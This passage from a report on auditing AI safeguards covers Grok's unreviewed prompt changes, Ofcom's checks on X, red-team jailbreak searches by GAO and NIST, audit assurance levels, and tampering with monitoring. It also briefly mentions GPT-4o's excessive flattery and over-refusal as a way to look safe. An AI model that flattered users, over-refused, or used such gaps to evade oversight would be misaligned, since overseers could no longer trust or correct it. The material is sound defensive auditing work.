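The published prompts did not help outsiders find the cause. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison first suspected a published line that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. He later found that the passage about offending people, which xAI blamed, had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) is more favourable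 to xAI, noting that it regularly releases prompts for several Grok products while Google DeepMind and Meta release none for their leading systems. Publishing prompts is useful, but an auditor should still compare the published prompt with the one in the request log.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using published versions of its past system prompts, and found that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Any such test would omit the July instructions that xAI had not published. A prompt history also cannot explain every change in behaviour. In April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

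The system prompt may not fully explain July either. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objects that changing a prompt does not push other companies' models into racism. A good output filter should have stopped praise for Hitler whatever the prompt said. On 8 July the Grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests that the earlier check was weak or absent, and an auditor would want any scores that check gave the offending replies.

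An auditor reviewing xAI's change controls could have asked these questions:

| Control | Question | What the 2025 incidents suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Can one person change the live prompt? | In May, someone got around the review |
| Coverage | Does the review include code that adds text to the prompt? | In July, the instructions came from such code |
| Testing | Does each update trigger a test of the complete system? | xAI described such tests, but they did not prevent the July failure |
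| Gradual release | Does an update first reach a small share of users? | xAI's July statement mentions no such step |
| Rollback | How quickly can staff detect and reverse a bad change? | About 16 hours in July |
| Record | Does the published prompt match the live one? | In July, it did not |

xAI's May promise was about employees who modify the prompt. If its new checks covered only the file containing the prompt, an update to other code could have bypassed them. An auditor can test this by asking the provider to add a harmless sentence to the prompt on a test copy of the system, using each route by which the prompt can be changed, and then checking whether the review catches it.

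Even with good controls, some bad instructions would be hard to detect before release. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, points out in *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) that no engineer can consider every combination of inputs. Single questions might have produced normal answers under the July update, because the problem depended partly on other people's posts. Daily control requests sent at a fixed hour would have had about a two-thirds chance of falling within the 16 hours, and would have needed to include hostile threads to reveal the problem.

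### Ofcom's October update on X

In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met these targets, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published in October. Ofcom had not yet reported results from its planned check of these figures against its own tests, so the response times still came from X's own data.

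The targets allow long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in an hour, it could leave the other 15% for more than six days and still meet both targets. Fast reviews can also reach the wrong decision, and Ofcom said it had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X removed illegal content. To check speed and accuracy, Ofcom could report suspected illegal posts on X, record the times and compare them with X's log entries.

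Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) describes Ofcom's own tests of X, and of Grok within X, in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom published that plan on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), so X could have known roughly when to expect the tests. For research on several platforms from summer 2026, Ofcom planned to use accounts that nobody could trace to it where necessary, which makes platforms less likely to treat the test accounts differently from others.

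Ofcom's evidence-gathering also exposed the gap in X's age checks that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says this happened only under specific conditions, and that X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the child-safety part of its investigation without making findings, so X has not been cleared on those duties. Test accounts can easily miss a fault that appears only under specific conditions. If X logs each account's age status and every view of a restricted post, searching those logs for views by unverified accounts would reveal such a fault much faster.

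The response times, removals and age gap concern X as a platform and do not show how often Grok makes prohibited pictures. Ofcom says the age gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The part of the October update about the chatbot lists restrictions on Standalone Grok, including the block on pornographic images for UK users and limits on sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters. Ofcom gave no failure rates for these restrictions. It also could not investigate the creation of illegal images within Standalone Grok, because of gaps in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots.

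### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and few expect an auditor to read these conversations. Removing names does not fully protect them, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town may still identify someone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

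Letting users opt out can bias the sample, since people who misuse the service have more reason to opt out. If the users who opt out produce 10% of the conversations and half of the missed failures, the failure rate in the remaining sample would be about 56% of the true rate. The auditor should at least receive the number of excluded conversations and their filter scores.

A provider can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete conversations after 30 days, keep scores, versions and decisions for two years, and preserve the full record when someone reports an incident. Auditors could then study how filter scores changed over time but not regrade deleted outputs. The provider could keep a digital fingerprint of each picture after deleting the file, so that if a victim finds a fake nude months later, the auditor can use the victim's copy to find its log entry.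 An exact fingerprint won't match if someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes the information that belongs in an incident report from the information that companies should keep for investigators who request it. The same distinction makes sense for filters. A public report on the photo editor would need to identify the stage that failed and the versions involved, but the provider could keep the uploaded photograph for supervised inspection.

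### When to audit again

UK law already ties some reassessments to events. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists a duty to update the risk assessment before making any significant change to a service. The law does not require a new technical audit each time, but an auditor can use a similar rule:

| Event | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New model or retrained filter | The full audit |
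| Change to a threshold, the system prompt or code that adds to it | Control requests, then a full test if results shift |
| New product, editing feature, country or age group | The full test for that addition |
| Newly published bypass | Fresh variations on it and a short expert search |
| Serious incident | A replay of the failure and a search for similar ones |
| Unexplained change in filter scores or the share of requests flagged | Control requests and a new sample of conversations |
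| Missing or altered logs | A test from unannounced accounts for the affected products |
| New law or content policy | Regrading of stored outputs, plus requests for anything newly prohibited |

A fall in flags may mean that fewer people are making prohibited requests or that the filter has become weaker. Auditors can tell which by sending control requests that the filter should flag.

Decisions about when to repeat an audit should also consider the combined effect of small changes. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have contributed to the problem. A provider that retests only after large changes could therefore miss a failure caused by several small ones. This is a good reason to keep the photo editor's 90-day expiry date even if no single event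 has triggered a new audit.

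## Reporting the findings and judging a finished audit

A 90-day expiry date protects readers only if the auditor includes it in the report, alongside the version tested and the changes that would invalidate the result sooner. Most readers will never see the logs, test requests or pictures, so they have to judge the audit from the report.

### What the report needs to contain

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for describing how an audit was carried out. An audit card can be a separate document or part of a longer report. Its six headings come from a survey of 25 earlier works, which the researchers refined by interviewing experts. Applied to the photo editor, they might look like this:

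| Heading | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| Who did the audit | Testers' skills, experience and hours, without names if necessary |
| What they tested | Scope statement, exact version, dates and expiry conditions |
| How they tested it | Test sets, attempts per photograph, grading rules, graders' error rates and confidence intervals |
| Access and resources | What testers could see and change, their budget, and any access the provider refused |
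| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could delay or edit the report |
| Review and communication | Who checked the methods, what the provider had removed, its reply, and a contact for corrections |

Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to explain the justification, assumptions and limitations of their choices. The justification for the limit of 20 attempts per photograph is that, under the EU ban, safeguards should withstand foreseeable rewording. The assumption is that few users would try more than 20 times, and the limitation is that the result doesn't cover those who do.

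The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each heading 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Three developer reports gave some information about integrity, but none of the seven reports by outside evaluators did. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, and reporting may have improved since. For example, METR's 2026 report on OpenAI's agents disclosed its payment terms and OpenAI's power to remove material.

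If a provider refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields. For example, if the photo editor's provider won't let the auditor search for accounts exempt from the filters, the auditor should report the refusal and the provider's reason, and should not conclude that all customers have the same protection.

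Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public could get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The auditor should mark each redaction and state its type, such as personal data or the wording of a bypass, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

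The company should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors and respond to the conclusions. OpenAI made a useful objection to GAO's covert test of four chatbots. According to IBTimes UK, it said GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own input, outside research and analysis. MeriTalk reports that GAO referred to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That is a good answer to whether the safeguards failed, but it doesn't address how much ChatGPT contributed. GAO could have settled that by labelling the source of each detail in the plans.

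### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for companies that make the most advanced models, to show how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. A higher level means stronger evidence, not a safer company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it may miss |
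|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Basic safeguard failures and obvious gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal signals, sample logs, incident records and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
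| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

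The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

The two higher levels are hard to reach mainly because auditors must know that nobody has withheld anything important, and an employee can switch off a safety feature in moments and leave little trace. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and a full account of how the company uses its computing power. Neither would guarantee that auditors learn about a filter that someone disabled for one customer.

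Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptographic proofs could ease this conflict, but they still need too much computation to be used at scale. The higher levels also require continuous monitoring. Researchers have made some progress on detecting changes to a model's weights from outside, but have done little work on detecting changes to filters or system prompts.

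The levels matter most when an audit's conclusion is reassuring. GAO's test would not qualify even for AAL-1, because the investigators had no inside access, but their successes are still valid evidence.

An auditor of the photo editor should be careful about using these labels. Access to filter scores and logs resembles AAL-2, but that level also covers the company's wider practices. A reader who saw "AAL-2" on a report about one product might assume the auditor had also examined the company's other products.

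### Wording the conclusions

A sound conclusion contains enough detail for readers to work out what it leaves open. The examples below are hypothetical:

| Weak wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|
| "The filters are secure." | "Two experts with filter scores found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours of combined work on version 3.2." |
| "The service blocks 99.6% of harmful requests." | "Eight of 2,000 photographs yielded a prohibited picture within 20 attempts (0.4%; 95% interval 0.2% to 0.8%). The service meets the 1% limit." |
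| "The filters don't work." | "Twenty-four of 300 photographs yielded a prohibited picture within 20 attempts (8%; 95% interval 5% to 12%). The service exceeds the 1% limit. In 19 of the 24 cases, the output filter did not run." |
| "The service exceeds the 1% limit." | "Two of 300 photographs yielded a prohibited picture within 20 attempts (0.7%; 95% interval 0.2% to 2.4%). The service has not shown that it meets the 1% limit, but the test was too small to show that it exceeds it." |

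Calling the filters "secure" implies that they would stop any attacker on any version. The accurate wording limits the claim to these testers, the hours they worked and the version they tested. The claim about 99.6% of requests is wrong because the auditor counted photographs and made up to 20 requests for each one.

A failing result needs the same care. A provider told that "the filters don't work" might replace them, whereas one given the detailed version might first find out why the output filter didn't run. In the last example, the service did not pass because the scope statement counts sampling error against it, but a newspaper would be wrong to report a failure rate above 1%.

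On its summary page, GAO describes the chatbots' output as feasible information that could assist an attacker, which its evidence supports. According to FedScoop, GAO also concluded that carrying out the "plans generated by AI" could have caused "grave harm". That goes further than the evidence, since the investigators had helped to assemble the plans and GAO did not assess whether an actual attack would succeed.

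Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 could also be more precise. It reports that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" and specifies the type of access, but not how many people searched or how many hours they worked.

### Whether to publish a bypass

If an auditor publishes a working bypass, anyone can copy it before the provider responds. If the auditor withholds it, other researchers can't check the result, and companies with the same weakness may not find out about it.

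GAO withheld its prompts and methods from the public. Scripps News reports that in an October letter, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, asked for any further detail GAO could share so that the company could "reproduce the results" and possibly strengthen its safeguards. This was reasonable, because a company can do little if it knows only that some unspecified method worked. OpenAI evidently had more information, since it was able to replay many of GAO's requests. GAO could privately tell Anthropic which account it used for the tests and on what dates, without sending any dangerous text. Anthropic could then look up the conversations in its own logs, if it still had them.

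Withholding findings can also protect institutions from embarrassment. In October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had about 40 researchers attack several AI systems for two days. The researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some developers may have started repairs, but nobody outside could check the findings. An auditor who withholds details should therefore publish the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

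Auditors have at least three alternatives to publishing everything at once:

- They can disclose the bypass privately to the provider. British and American government testers worked this way with Anthropic in 2025, as CyberScoop reported. The provider can start repairs immediately, but the public has to trust its account of whether they worked.
- They can delay publication until a fixed date, which gives the provider a reason to hurry. This doesn't help with an open model, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using the faulty version.
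- They can give the full record to a second trusted reviewer, such as another government institute, who publishes only whether the evidence supports the findings. The reviewer could also have settled OpenAI's objection by checking which details came from ChatGPT. If the tested version is no longer available, however, the reviewer can check the transcripts but not repeat the test.

How much to disclose depends on how much harm one success could cause and how many people already know the method. For the photo editor, the auditor could reasonably disclose the findings privately, then publish the general method after a month or two. For attack planning or biological weapons, the auditor should keep the exact requests secret indefinitely and use a second reviewer. The case for secrecy is weaker if the method is already common on public forums, because attackers can find it there.

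### Verifying a repair

A provider's reply to an audit often includes a claim that it has fixed the problem. The auditor should test that claim in four ways, as in this hypothetical repair to the photo editor:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bypass on 20 photographs | Worked on 17 | Worked on 0 |
| 50 variants that the provider had not seen | 40 worked | 6 worked |
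| Fresh search by new testers | First bypass after 6 hours | First bypass after 21 hours |
| 2,000 permitted edits | 24 blocked (1.2%) | 90 blocked (4.5%) |

The reported bypass may still work occasionally, since zero successes on 20 photographs is consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%. The variants show that the repair covers more than one wording, but six of them still work, and an attacker needs only one.

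The fresh search is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the repair had made no difference and the chance of success were constant, the second search would take at least 3.5 times as long as the first in about 22% of cases. The auditor would need several independent searches before and after the repair to measure the improvement with any confidence.

Testing with permitted edits shows that the service now exceeds its 2% limit on false blocks. These edits should include some that resemble the bypass, because the repair is most likely to block those by mistake. If the bypass used a beach scene, for example, they should include edits of ordinary beach photographs.

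The auditor should run these tests on the public service from unannounced accounts, since a repair may exist only on the auditor's copy. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's requests without permission. They suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Canary data is useful for text models but may not reveal that engineers have adjusted a filter by hand, so the auditor should hold back some variants for the next audit.

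### Ten questions for the reader of an audit

1. **Does the result apply to the system in use today?** Compare the product, version, country and account type with your own, then check the expiry conditions.
2. **Who defined failure?** If the provider did, look for harms or products that its definition leaves out.
3. **Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could change the report?** Ask whether the company hired other auditors whose reports it did not publish.
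4. **What did the auditor request but not receive?** An audit with no refusals may have been very open, or the auditor may have asked for little.
5. **Who searched for bypasses, for how long, and what could they see?** "Extensive red-teaming" doesn't answer any of this.
6. **How many independent cases did the auditor test?** Thirty versions of one request may provide little more information than a single version.
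7. **Who graded the outputs, and how often were they wrong?** If a judge model did the grading, look for checks by people on outputs it passed as well as those it flagged.
8. **Does the confidence interval include the pass mark?** If so, the test was too small to show which side of the limit the service is on.
9. **How many permitted requests did the service block?** A low miss rate is easy to achieve by refusing almost everything.
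10. **Has anyone outside the company verified the repairs?** If the only evidence is that the reported examples no longer work, the weakness may still be there.
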